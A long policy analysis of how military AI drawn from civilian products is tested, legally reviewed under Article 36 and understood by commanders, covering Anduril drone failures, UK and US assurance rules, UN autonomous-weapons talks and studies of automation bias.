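The American company Anduril builds its drones for armed forces but sells them ready-made, and it describes its Altius drone as battle-ready. Early in the full-scale war, it sent Ukraine about 40 Ghost drones, which are small reconnaissance helicopters, according to a person with direct knowledge cited in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Four people said the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated the soldiers. One source said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans.

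Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at the time and that it had applied the lessons to a new model, the Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023. In early 2025, a Ghost spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany. The company blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the fault.

The Altius, which can carry explosives, had a similar history. Two sources told Reuters that Anduril initially sent about 100 of them to Ukraine in 2023. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 because they lost communication and missed their targets, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril maintains that its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets.

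In March 2025, after the SBU had stopped using the drone, Britain announced a £30 million contract to send more of them to Ukraine. The British defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had since received them and was satisfied. Both accounts could be true, since a drone that fails against jamming in one place may work over the Black Sea. The Ukrainian armed forces declined to comment, citing secrecy laws, so outsiders can only compare the claims of a buyer and a seller with those of anonymous users.

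In November 2025 two more Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. On the same day the Pentagon announced a further purchase worth up to $50 million.

Anduril called the incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. It didn't say how those flights ended, and Reuters couldn't find out how many had failed. Anduril could settle the matter by publishing the failure rate, since two crashes would be a decent record for a new drone over 500 flights but a terrible one over ten.

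Anduril's broader defence is that it develops products by testing constantly and breaking things. "We do fail… a lot," it told the Journal, as quoted by Sherwood News. This defence is more convincing for the crashes in Florida, since a company whose tests never fail is probably testing too gently, than for those in Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the product. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that established contractors were trying to knock the company down. That may well be true, but the Florida crashes were reported in an Air Force test summary, not by rivals.

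None of the causes reported here involves target recognition. Recognition may still have failed, since a wrong identification is much easier to overlook than a crash.

### What Britain requires

The British directive applies to defence staff at every stage of a system's life, from early research to disposal. When the ministry buys a civilian drone or robot with AI, staff must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the product was designed for and those it will meet in war. They must then test how far its performance drops in those conditions. For a camera drone that follows cyclists, the delta would include jamming, decoys and people trying to fool it.

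The ministry must have as much confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI it develops itself. If a supplier doesn't provide enough evidence, the ministry's own team may have to produce the rest. A supplier that builds on free software must argue convincingly that using it hasn't undermined confidence in the product.

The directive requires staff to set performance targets and to demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the danger of failure, but it doesn't specify whether that means 60 trials without a failure or 3,000. A single number would hardly suit a document that covers both personnel software and weapons. The drawback is that each project team has to choose its own number, often while someone is waiting for the product.

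Teams may also argue that a system is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. This is a fair standard, but applying it requires data on the people as well as the system. For example, a team would have to measure how often pilots confuse vans with military trucks before claiming that a detector does so no more often.

Some requirements would be very hard for off-the-shelf products to meet. The ministry wants the origins of all training and testing data documented, which a company that started from a free vision model may be unable to do. The directive lets teams adapt requirements that a product can't meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. It also bars the ministry from adopting AI at all where the uncertainty is too great. The ministry could show which of these rules matters more in practice by publishing how often teams use each.

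The directive binds officials directly but binds suppliers only through their contracts. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* found that the directive's duties to monitor performance and renew assurance after changes don't yet translate into concrete contract terms. An official may therefore have a duty to retest an updated model but no contractual right to the information needed to do so.

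### Testing a hundred models at once

Britain's AI Model Arena addresses the problem of sellers testing their own products. Suppliers submit models, and the platform runs up to 100 of them on the same defence tasks, scoring their performance, reliability, robustness and security, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*. The ministry developed the platform with the British company Advai and a government investment fund, after the Royal Navy tried side-by-side tests. It went live in March 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

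A common test is better than relying on brochures, but the top score in a large field tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. If 100 equally good models each label 90% of pictures correctly, with unrelated mistakes, the best of them would score about 95% on a 200-picture test by luck. A buyer who wrote that 95% into a contract would still be getting a 90% model. Testing the winner again on new pictures corrects this error.

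The Arena's competitions could include this. One opened in September 2026 for computer vision on autonomous drones that operate in swarms over land. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* describes a first stage, from 16 September to 11 October, that uses a fixed dataset. In the second stage, which runs to 30 October, suppliers work with military users on increasingly representative data. Those who succeed go on to a third stage in early 2027. The notice calls for strong detection of military objects. It doesn't mention civilian ones, although the dataset may include them.

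The ministry makes two claims about the Arena that don't fit together well. It presents the platform as a first sorting step, with more comprehensive tests to follow before deployment. It also predicts that automated evaluation will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. The first claim is modest and believable. The second may come true for recognition in recorded images, but tests run on a server can't show how a drone behaves when rain blurs its lens. A busy project team may still treat a good Arena score as the whole test.

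### Whether American rules ask for the right tests

Lugo and Davis studied whether US purchasing rules tell officials what to test. The Pentagon buys most of its software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules from 2020 that replaced slow, hardware-style purchasing with repeated small releases. The researchers invented two programmes and followed the planning documents each would have to produce. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. The other was ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights, included as a control to show whether any vagueness in the rules was specific to AI.

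They compared the two in five areas and graded the guidance for the targeting system as explicit, partial or absent.

| Area | Grade | Main weakness for the targeting system |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rights to it | Partial | No set standards for the data's origin or the quality of its labels |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking data, model and released version |
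| Upkeep after release | Partial | No set point at which falling performance forces a review |
| Human oversight | Partial | No fixed check that a person can override the system |

The existing rules were generally adequate for the flight planner in all five areas, so the weakness seems to lie in how they deal with AI.

The good grade for testing depends on offices finding extra guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. The core rules describe tests in general terms, and only this guidance explains how to set standards for software whose results vary with conditions. An office that doesn't find it may test the targeting system much as it would the flight planner.

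One analyst, with experience of defence purchasing, did all the grading in the study, and another expert might have drawn the line between "partial" and "explicit" elsewhere. The study also covers only the planning phase of imaginary programmes. It is evidence of what the rules require, but not of how well the Pentagon tests its AI, because an office could do far more than the rules require or ignore them.

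One suggestion is to create a separate track for AI within the pathway, with required documents on training data and fixed triggers for retraining, withdrawal and renewed approval. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the US defence department, argues that clear requirements would speed up the adoption of AI, because uncertainty about tests and requirements has slowed it. This is plausible for suppliers that currently have to guess what each office will want to see.

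The missing triggers matter most for products that change often. Lugo and Davis warn that without them, an office may treat a retrained model as a routine software update and skip the performance checks. The targeting system would then go back into service with test results from the previous model.

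## Legal review of weapons and software built from civilian products

If a retrained targeting system returns to service on the basis of its old test results, it also relies on its old legal review, if it ever had one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", in the text reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds it, would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Means of warfare are roughly the equipment forces fight with, and methods are the ways they use it.

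A state can adopt a product without paying for it, so the rule covers gifts from companies and allies as well as purchases. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the ICRC, applies the rule to weapons that a state buys off the shelf and to weapons that are new only to that state. A donor's review doesn't replace the recipient's. Even if the Pentagon reviewed the Auterion guidance kits, Ukraine would still have to do its own review, because different treaties bind the two countries.

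### Which states have to review

Ukraine, Russia and the United Kingdom are parties to the Protocol. Ukraine ratified it in 1990 and the United Kingdom in 1998, and Russia inherited the Soviet Union's 1989 ratification. In the foreword to a report on humanitarian law from Ukraine's Ministry of Defense (2024), Rustem Umerov, then defence minister, confirmed that Ukraine had taken on broad obligations under the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols.

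The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of new weapons since the 1970s. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Article 36 arguably reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Other lawyers doubt this, partly because so few states are known to carry out reviews. The question has little effect on American practice today, but if Article 36 is customary law, the United States would have to review new weapons even if the Pentagon dropped its policy.

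Article 36 doesn't bind suppliers, so Nvidia has no duty under it to review weapons that contain its computers. The article also doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so a state that says nothing about a weapon may still have reviewed it.

### What a reviewer needs to know

A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties do for biological and chemical weapons. The reviewer then asks whether forces can aim the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects, since the law forbids weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. This is easy to answer for a rifle, but for a guidance module the reviewer needs to know which objects the software recognises, how often it flags civilian ones, what the pilot sees, whether the pilot can call off the attack, and where units will fly it.

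A reviewer can answer some of these questions from test results, but the law doesn't set an acceptable error rate. In the earlier example of a busy road, about 30% of the vehicles flagged by a detector were civilian. A reviewer might compare that with the error rate of the weapon the drone replaces, or ask how many of the mistakes a pilot would catch.

Article 36 covers prohibitions in "some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can approve a module for some places and forbid it in others.

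Reviewers judge a weapon by its expected use and don't have to imagine every possible misuse. A civilian product's manual describes its civilian use, so the army has to write its own description of how it will use the product before a lawyer can judge it. Assaad and Dorsey point out that compliance is harder to assess when the civilian and military purposes differ widely.

### A civilian drone with a guidance module

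A civilian camera drone becomes part of a weapon when soldiers fit it with explosives, and an army that plans to use it this way has to review it. It is less clear whether the army needs another review when it adds a guidance module to a piloted drone that its lawyers have already approved.

One argument is that the module is only an aiming aid, since the explosive is the same, the pilot still picks the target, and nobody reviews a rifle again because it has a better sight. The opposing argument is that the module changes what the weapon does, since a pilot who could once steer away until the last second may now be unable to intervene over the last 500 metres. Lawand's guide includes existing weapons if a modification alters their function, but lawyers can still disagree about whether this one does.

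A drone needs a new legal review if jamming can cut the pilot's link after the pilot locks on to a target. The reviewer must then consider what happens if the tracker switches to a nearby vehicle or a passer-by arrives, neither of which the review of the piloted drone would have covered. Comparing the tracker to a rifle sight is much more accurate for a drone on a fibre-optic cable, because the pilot can steer it until impact.

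Reviewing every combination would take too long, since 10 modules and 20 types of drone make 200 pairs. Lawyers could instead review each module once, for a stated range of drones and lock distances, and repeat the review only if a unit wanted to use the module outside that range.

### A new list of object types

If a unit changes only the list of objects its drones look for, a lawyer could compare this to giving a missile new coordinates. Commanders choose targets for every attack under the rules on distinction and precautions, and Article 36 doesn't require a weapons review for each choice.

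But coordinates identify one place, whereas a label such as "propane tank" applies to anything the software classifies as one. If a drone selects its own target, the person who adds the label is deciding to attack an object that nobody has seen. Whether the attack is lawful depends partly on how well the software recognises propane tanks, and a review based on tests with lorries and armoured vehicles provides no evidence of that. Such a drone needs a new review unless the earlier one covered the added type. The case for a new review is weaker if a pilot confirms every target, although someone should still test the new label.

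Even removing an object type can cause harm. If a unit deletes "bus", the software may give buses the next most likely label, such as "lorry". A sensible approval would let units reduce the types of object the drone may attack, but not the types it can recognise.

### An update from the supplier

Machine-learning models can change after deployment, so Assaad and Dorsey argue that a single review beforehand is no longer enough. They suggest that continuous or repeated reviews may be necessary. The treaty doesn't specify when to repeat a review. Goussac and Boulanin note that the treaty doesn't define "new", so it is unclear at what point in its design, purchase or upkeep an AI product counts as new.

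If every release required a new legal review, lawyers would have to complete one about every 12 days for a product that changed as often as Delta did in 2022. But without any repeat reviews, a supplier could replace the whole model under an old approval. Lawyers could repeat the review only when an update could change the earlier conclusion, but they may not know which updates those are because they depend on the supplier's description, and the supplier may honestly describe a harmful update as an improvement.

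For example, an update to the detector on the busy road might raise the share of military vehicles it flags from 95% to 97%, and the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags from 2% to 4%. The supplier can truthfully announce better detection, but among that road's 100 military and 2,000 civilian vehicles, the new version finds two more military vehicles and wrongly flags 40 more civilian ones.

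Lawyers could write an error limit into the approval, such as misidentifying no more than 2% of civilian vehicles in a fixed set of test videos. Software updates that stayed within the limit would keep the approval, so lawyers wouldn't have to review minor changes such as a new battery display. Updates that exceeded it would go back to them. An update that adds automatic target selection needs a new review however well it scores, because a person no longer confirms the target.

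### Software that proposes targets

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 applies to decision-support software. Goussac and Boulanin observe that some military AI may not count as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Such software helps officers choose targets, as paper maps and intelligence analysts do, and armies don't review those as weapons. An officer still makes the decision, and the drone or gun used to carry it out should already have been reviewed.

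The argument for reviewing software that ranks targets is that it influences an attack much more than a map does. Assaad and Dorsey want reviews to cover decision-support systems and to look beyond weapons to the means and methods of warfare. They cite Project Maven, an American system that began as a tool for analysing video. Its operators experimented with it and ended up using it for targeting. A review of the original tool wouldn't have covered that use, so Assaad and Dorsey think such a change should trigger a new review.

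Delta could raise the same problem. It grew step by step from a map into a system that can assign targets to units, so there may have been no single point when a review was obviously due. The text of Article 36 doesn't clearly require a review of such a system, but it would be prudent to review any function that proposes specific targets, even if the basic map doesn't need one.

Such a review would have to look at how officers use the software. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that reportedly generated large numbers of targets in Gaza, could in principle have met the formal criteria of Article 36. In their account, which relies on press reports, much of the danger came from the speed and scale of use. If software proposes 240 targets during an officer's eight-hour shift, for example, the officer has two minutes for each. To judge whether that is enough,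 a lawyer may need to review the whole procedure as a method of warfare, because a review of the software alone may not show how much time officers have.

### What is known of Brave1's legal check

Goussac and Boulanin write that products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 can fund or market them. The review is meant to show how a product complies with Ukrainian law, international humanitarian law and NATO-compatible standards. Their source is an essay in The Cairo Review, so the two accounts are not independent. The essay adds that legal experts, ethicists and cybersecurity advisers take part in the review. Brave1 Market probably also lists some products that never had this review.

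Goussac and Boulanin found few details about how Brave1 conducts these reviews. They cite *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the report of a meeting in Geneva where government experts described their national practices.

Brave1's experts could carry out a full Article 36 review, because the treaty lets each state decide who does it. But neither account explains whether the experts see test results, whether they can reject a product, or whether they must check a product again after it is modified. If Brave1 published the number of products it had rejected or sent back for changes, outsiders could begin to judge how strict the check is.

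The defence ministry may also carry out its own reviews. Its 2024 report has a section on legal assessments under Article 36, but it came out months before Brave1 Market opened, so it doesn't cover how the state treats products listed there. Few states publish such a report, and the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* (2025) points out that Ukraine did so during a war. The ministry had a reason to present itself well. In its *Delivery of humanitarian aid by drone and evacuation of civilians*, one of its lawyers, Lieutenant Colonel Inna Zavorotko, described the report as a way to show Ukraine's partners that it respects the law and as a call for more military aid.

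The defence ministry's codification procedure doesn't show whether anyone carries out a legal review either. None of the five documents it requires from makers is a legal review, but the review is the state's responsibility, so the state may do one separately.

### Ukrainian policy after the white paper

In a June 2024 consultation paper, the Ministry of Digital Transformation ruled out proposing regulation of defence AI because it wanted innovation to stay fast. The paper couldn't cancel Ukraine's duties under Article 36 or the defence ministry's 2017 order on applying humanitarian law in the armed forces. But it made Ukraine less likely to pass a law soon specifying when an update or a new target list needs a review.

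*The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), from the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, contains more recent guidelines for drones, dated 2025. They cover combat operations, reconnaissance and any other use of unmanned systems that affects military operations. Their stated legal basis is the Geneva Conventions, Ukrainian statutes and the 2017 order. Such guidelines can help a unit apply the law, but they are not new regulation, which the digital ministry ruled out.

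Ukraine has also aligned itself with the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to The Cairo Review. The declaration supports human control and safeguards but is not legally binding.

### Why civilian AI law leaves the gap open

Ukraine's plans for civilian AI draw on the EU AI Act. Copying the Act would not help with weapons, because it excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether or not they have been modified. The Act's preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Weapons would therefore still fall under Article 36 and its undefined terms.

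The exclusion depends on the system's purpose. A company that sells an image-recognition system for a civilian use that the Act classes as high-risk must document its data, test its accuracy and build in record-keeping. If a drone maker puts the same system into a purely military guidance module, the Act requires none of this for the module. A reviewer could still ask for the civilian documents, but they might describe how the system performs at an airport gate instead of over a muddy road. For a free vision model or a small computer, such documents may not exist, because a general-purpose part isn't a high-risk system by itself.

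The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, which is how Clearview built its database, but the ban doesn't cover systems exclusively for military use. The Act doesn't apply in Ukraine in any case, because Ukraine isn't an EU member.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The latest round of expert talks was supposed to end before 2026 if possible, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. It ended on 5 September 2026 with a final report that campaigners thought much too weak. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*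 (2026) reports that a record number of states by then supported negotiating binding rules.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia also dragged out the talks. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection could have stopped the proposal.

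The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because states have agreed to write a text but could fulfil the mandate in 2028 with a non-binding one.

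Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua. A domestic law would restrict only Ukraine, whereas a protocol could also restrict Russia if Russia joined it, so this position need not conflict with the white paper.

Even a strong protocol would probably not cover most of the commercial AI in this war. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and SIPRI (2025) uses almost the same definition. A protocol on those terms would cover Russia's newest Molniya drones if Ukrainian experts are right about them. It would not cover Delta or a Kolibri drone whose pilot confirms each target, and it would cover a Jetson computer only as part of an autonomous weapon. However, a maker could bring a drone within the rules with an update that removed the pilot's confirmation.

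Where the rules did apply, they could cover the commercial software inside a weapon. The expert group's draft includes measures to prevent harm throughout an autonomous weapon's life, such as legal reviews, and introduces them with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked states to delete the phrase because many of them are already legally required to review weapons. If the phrase stays, a government could treat that existing duty as voluntary.

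### New rules or better use of old ones

Supporters of a new treaty can point out that Article 36 lets each state judge its own weapons in private, using undefined terms. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would make part of the legal review much easier, because a lawyer could start by checking whether an autonomous drone's target list includes people instead of deciding how many mistakes are too many.

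The opposing argument is that the law already covers every weapon, however new. Commanders have the same duties towards civilians whether they use a rifle or a drone that chooses its own target. A treaty definition could also become outdated soon after states agreed on it, because guidance modules change within months. Another argument against a complete ban, from the essay in The Cairo Review, is that Russia and other authoritarian states are unlikely to stop developing such weapons. These arguments aren't wrong just because the United States, Russia and Israel have an interest in keeping their options open.

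Existing law is strongest on how forces must behave in an attack and much weaker on when a changed product needs another review. An autonomous-weapons treaty would leave out decision support and most guidance modules. Governments can fix these gaps themselves. Ukraine's defence ministry used an order to apply humanitarian law in 2017, and it could issue another without the agreement of 127 other states. The new order could list the changes that require another review by the ministry's lawyers, and it could cover software that proposes targets.

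## How much commanders must understand

A legal review may approve a guidance module for open country and forbid it in towns, but that limit protects civilians only if the officer who orders the attack knows about it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent during the attack that the target is civilian, they must call it off.

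The word "feasible" makes some allowance for the difficulties of war. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders have to decide based on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This excuses much ignorance about the enemy, who is hiding, but less about a guidance module, because the unit could have questioned the maker weeks before the battle.

### What the officer needs and what engineers can keep

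Each of these duties raises a practical question about the module. Most modules never check what they are following, so the officer has to finish verifying the target before the pilot locks on. To choose between weapons, the officer has to know how the module fails compared with the unit's other options, such as a drone on a fibre-optic cable. To weigh the harm, the officer has to know what else the drone might hit if it loses its target. The officer may also have to call off the attack, and so needs to know when that stops being possible.

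If jamming cuts the radio link over the last 300 metres, the pilot of a drone flying at 60 km/h cannot steer it for the final 18 seconds. In that time, a pedestrian can walk 25 metres and a car at 50 km/h can travel 250 metres. An officer who wrongly believes that the pilot can steer until impact has no reason to order a check of the road for 250 metres in each direction before the link is lost.

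A reasonable test of whether the officer needs to know a fact is whether it could change the order. By that test, the officer doesn't need to know the source code, the design of the neural network or the name of the chip. If the developers trained the software on sharp daylight photographs, the officer only needs to know that it is unreliable at dusk. Artillery officers already work this way. They know how widely shells scatter and how far the fragments fly, but they don't have to know the chemistry of the explosive.

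This division of labour depends on somebody explaining the engineering honestly and completely. An officer who hears only that a detector wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles may not realise that, on a busy road, almost a third of the vehicles it flags could be civilian.

### How the written standards describe understanding

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must certify that operators have had training in what the system can do and how to use it lawfully. They don't have to certify commanders, only provide training and doctrine that ensure commanders understand the system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. This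 is odd, since the commander often decides where the operator may use the weapon.

The directive also incorporates five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The "traceable" principle requires "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". This is broader than the training rule because it includes how developers built the system. But it doesn't identify the relevant personnel, so a project could meet it with two well-informed engineers and a commander who knows very little about the system.

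Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires that "relevant individuals" appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. NATO's 2021 principles call for applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent". The difference in wording matters because a module with an excellent manual is understandable even if nobody in the brigade has read the manual or understands the module.

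None of these texts binds a Ukrainian brigade. The closest standard that Ukraine has endorsed is the non-binding Political Declaration of 2023. It calls for training people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limitations and are less likely to defer to the machine.

*Responsible by Design* (2025) is the newest of the international texts. It comes from GC REAIM, a global commission on military AI that the Dutch foreign ministry set up. Its executive summary calls for "informed human decisions" and for design, testing and deployment that suit the context.

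| Standard | Who should understand | What they should understand | Word that sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, check before fielding | Operators and commanders | How the weapon's autonomy works and where it fails | "Adequate" training |
| US "traceable" principle | "Relevant personnel" | Technology, development and operation | "Appropriate" |
| UK principle | "Relevant individuals" | Systems and their outputs | "Appropriately" |
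| NATO principle | Nobody in particular | AI applications | "Appropriately" |
| Political Declaration | People who use AI or approve its use | Capabilities and limitations | "Sufficiently" |
| GC REAIM, executive summary | People who make the decisions | Not specified | "Informed" |

No word in the last column sets a measurable level. If one brigade showed its officers a ten-minute video about a module and another gave its officers a two-day course with a test, both could say that their officers had an appropriate understanding, and an investigator would struggle to prove either wrong.

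Human Rights Watch (2023) likewise objects that neither the 2023 American directive nor its predecessor makes clear what an appropriate level of human judgement is, or who decides. It also points out that the newer version replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons and so has an interest in finding national policy weak, but anyone can check these points against the text.

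### Why governments prefer a flexible word

The United States chose the vague wording on purpose. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States explained at the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of human judgement depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. A gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles may have a few seconds to fire, but almost nothing else approaches a ship at that speed. Its commander has to know when to switch it on and which directions to keep clear. The commander of a drone unit near a village has more time but far more ways to hit the wrong thing. Requiring the same course for both would waste the ship commander's time or leave the drone commander unprepared.

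This is a good argument against requiring the same level of understanding for every weapon, but an army could still set a level for each one. For a given module, it could briefly describe 20 situations and ask officers whether the module is likely to fail in each. If the pass mark were 16 correct answers, an officer who guessed every answer would pass only about 0.6% of the time. The questions for a ship's gun would be different, but "appropriate" would have a measurable meaning for both.

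Directive 3000.09 requires two senior offices to write "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the ethical principles, including the principle on understanding. Whether a commander can rely on that principle therefore depends mostly on how well those offices write the requirements.

The Pentagon seems to have too few people to teach its guidelines on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October 2026 review of military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress. The division that manages education about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and three people can't teach a whole department. The auditors also surveyed ten officials about their projects. Four said that their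 projects' requirements did not match the department's tenets on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems in use. The survey is weaker evidence than the staffing figure, because ten officials can't represent more than 300 projects and some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

### Which commercial tools the American directive would cover

Directive 3000.09 classes terminal guidance as "semi-autonomous" as long as an operator selects the target. A typical Ukrainian module would therefore not need the approval from senior officials that autonomous weapons require, although the rules on training would still apply. A drone that dives at any propane tank it recognises would count as autonomous, because under the directive an operator who chooses only a general class of object hasn't selected a target.

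The boundary is hard to apply when the target moves. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks seen by a reconnaissance flight 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 20 km/h, each could be within 6.7 km of where it started, an area of about 140 square kilometres. If the drones search that area for single tanks, it is doubtful that they are still attacking what the commander approved. The commander would have to know beforehand whether the software ends the attack when the formation breaks apart or searches for individual tanks.

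The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon, which probably excludes most decision-support systems. An American officer who uses a platform to rank targets still has duties under the law of armed conflict, and the ethical principles apply to AI across the department. But the directive's specific rules on training and clear controls don't apply to the platform.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals and the pre-fielding check that training is adequate. The duty to train would remain, but no senior official would have to confirm that the training had taken place. Wartime purchases are the most likely to need such a waiver.

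The directive may also change soon, or may already have changed. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement. Annual reviews are sensible for technology that changes this quickly. The 90-day deadline is harder to defend, because the difficult part of the update is deciding what commanders must know, which takes evidence.

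American thinking about the commander's role is also changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine, which it has not published. Bloomberg saw the text and described it in a report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine predicts that systems in which a person starts each action will give way to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If the prediction comes true, commanders will need to know more, because they will have to recognise in time that something has gone wrong with an action they did not have to think through before it started. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them.

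### What a pilot, a commander and a planner can each know

The pilot sees most closely how the module behaves in use. After 50 flights, a pilot may know that the outline round the target trembles before the lock breaks, which the designers may never have noticed. The pilot can also learn from practice how far away a vehicle can be before it is too blurred to make out. But 50 flights are too few to reveal rare errors, so a pilot may trust a module that still makes serious mistakes.

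A unit commander knows less about the module but more about the area where it will be used. The commander can find out whether families still live along a road, how strong the jamming is and whether another unit is nearby. Learning how the software behaves around civilian cars requires a test, and if a Ukrainian brigade ordered the module itself, there may be no higher headquarters that has seen test results. If the brigade flies five kinds of module and each maker releases an update every month, its commander would also have to keep track of 60 versions a year. It would be more realistic for one officer to follow the versions and tell the commander only about changes that affect where or how the unit may attack.

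A targeting officer, by contrast, picks targets from a screen at headquarters. This officer may never see the drone but has to judge whether a marker on the map deserves an attack. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) offers three questions for such users. Is it clear what the system is for and what it isn't for? Does its training data support its conclusions? Does the person understand its output well enough for person and machine to work together as one system?

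Part of the second question is practical rather than technical. Probasco and colleagues show overhead pictures of Houston, Russia and Germany, and warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily do well in the other two places. A targeting officer can't inspect a commercial platform's training data, but can ask where it came from and, if nobody knows, demand a second source before acting on a marker. Probasco and colleagues also advise scrutinizing software that predicts what people will do more closely than software that calculates where a missile will land, because few models that predict behavior have been adequately validated. That advice applies directly to assistants that try to forecast Russian moves.

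Senior commanders are too far away to supervise individual attacks, but they are in the best position to see rare failures. They can also order a test, which a brigade can't easily do, or ban a module everywhere. To use that power, they have to receive reports of failures from below and pass limits back down, but they don't need to know how to fly a drone.

### When people defer to the machine

Knowing a system's limits helps only if people act on that knowledge when the software disagrees with them. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

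In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people trust AI too much when deciding whether to kill. Volunteers briefly saw pictures, judged whether they showed enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their judgement, and their accuracy fell substantially.

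A small calculation shows why this is so damaging. Suppose a robot gives random advice on a two-way choice, and a person who is right 70% of the time gives way in 60% of the cases where they disagree. In those cases the person ends up right 46% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin and well below the 70% they would have achieved by ignoring the robot. A real module gives much better advice than a random one, so some deference is sensible. The danger is that people will defer just as readily at dusk or in rain, when the advice is poor but the screen looks the same.

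In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to defer to AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

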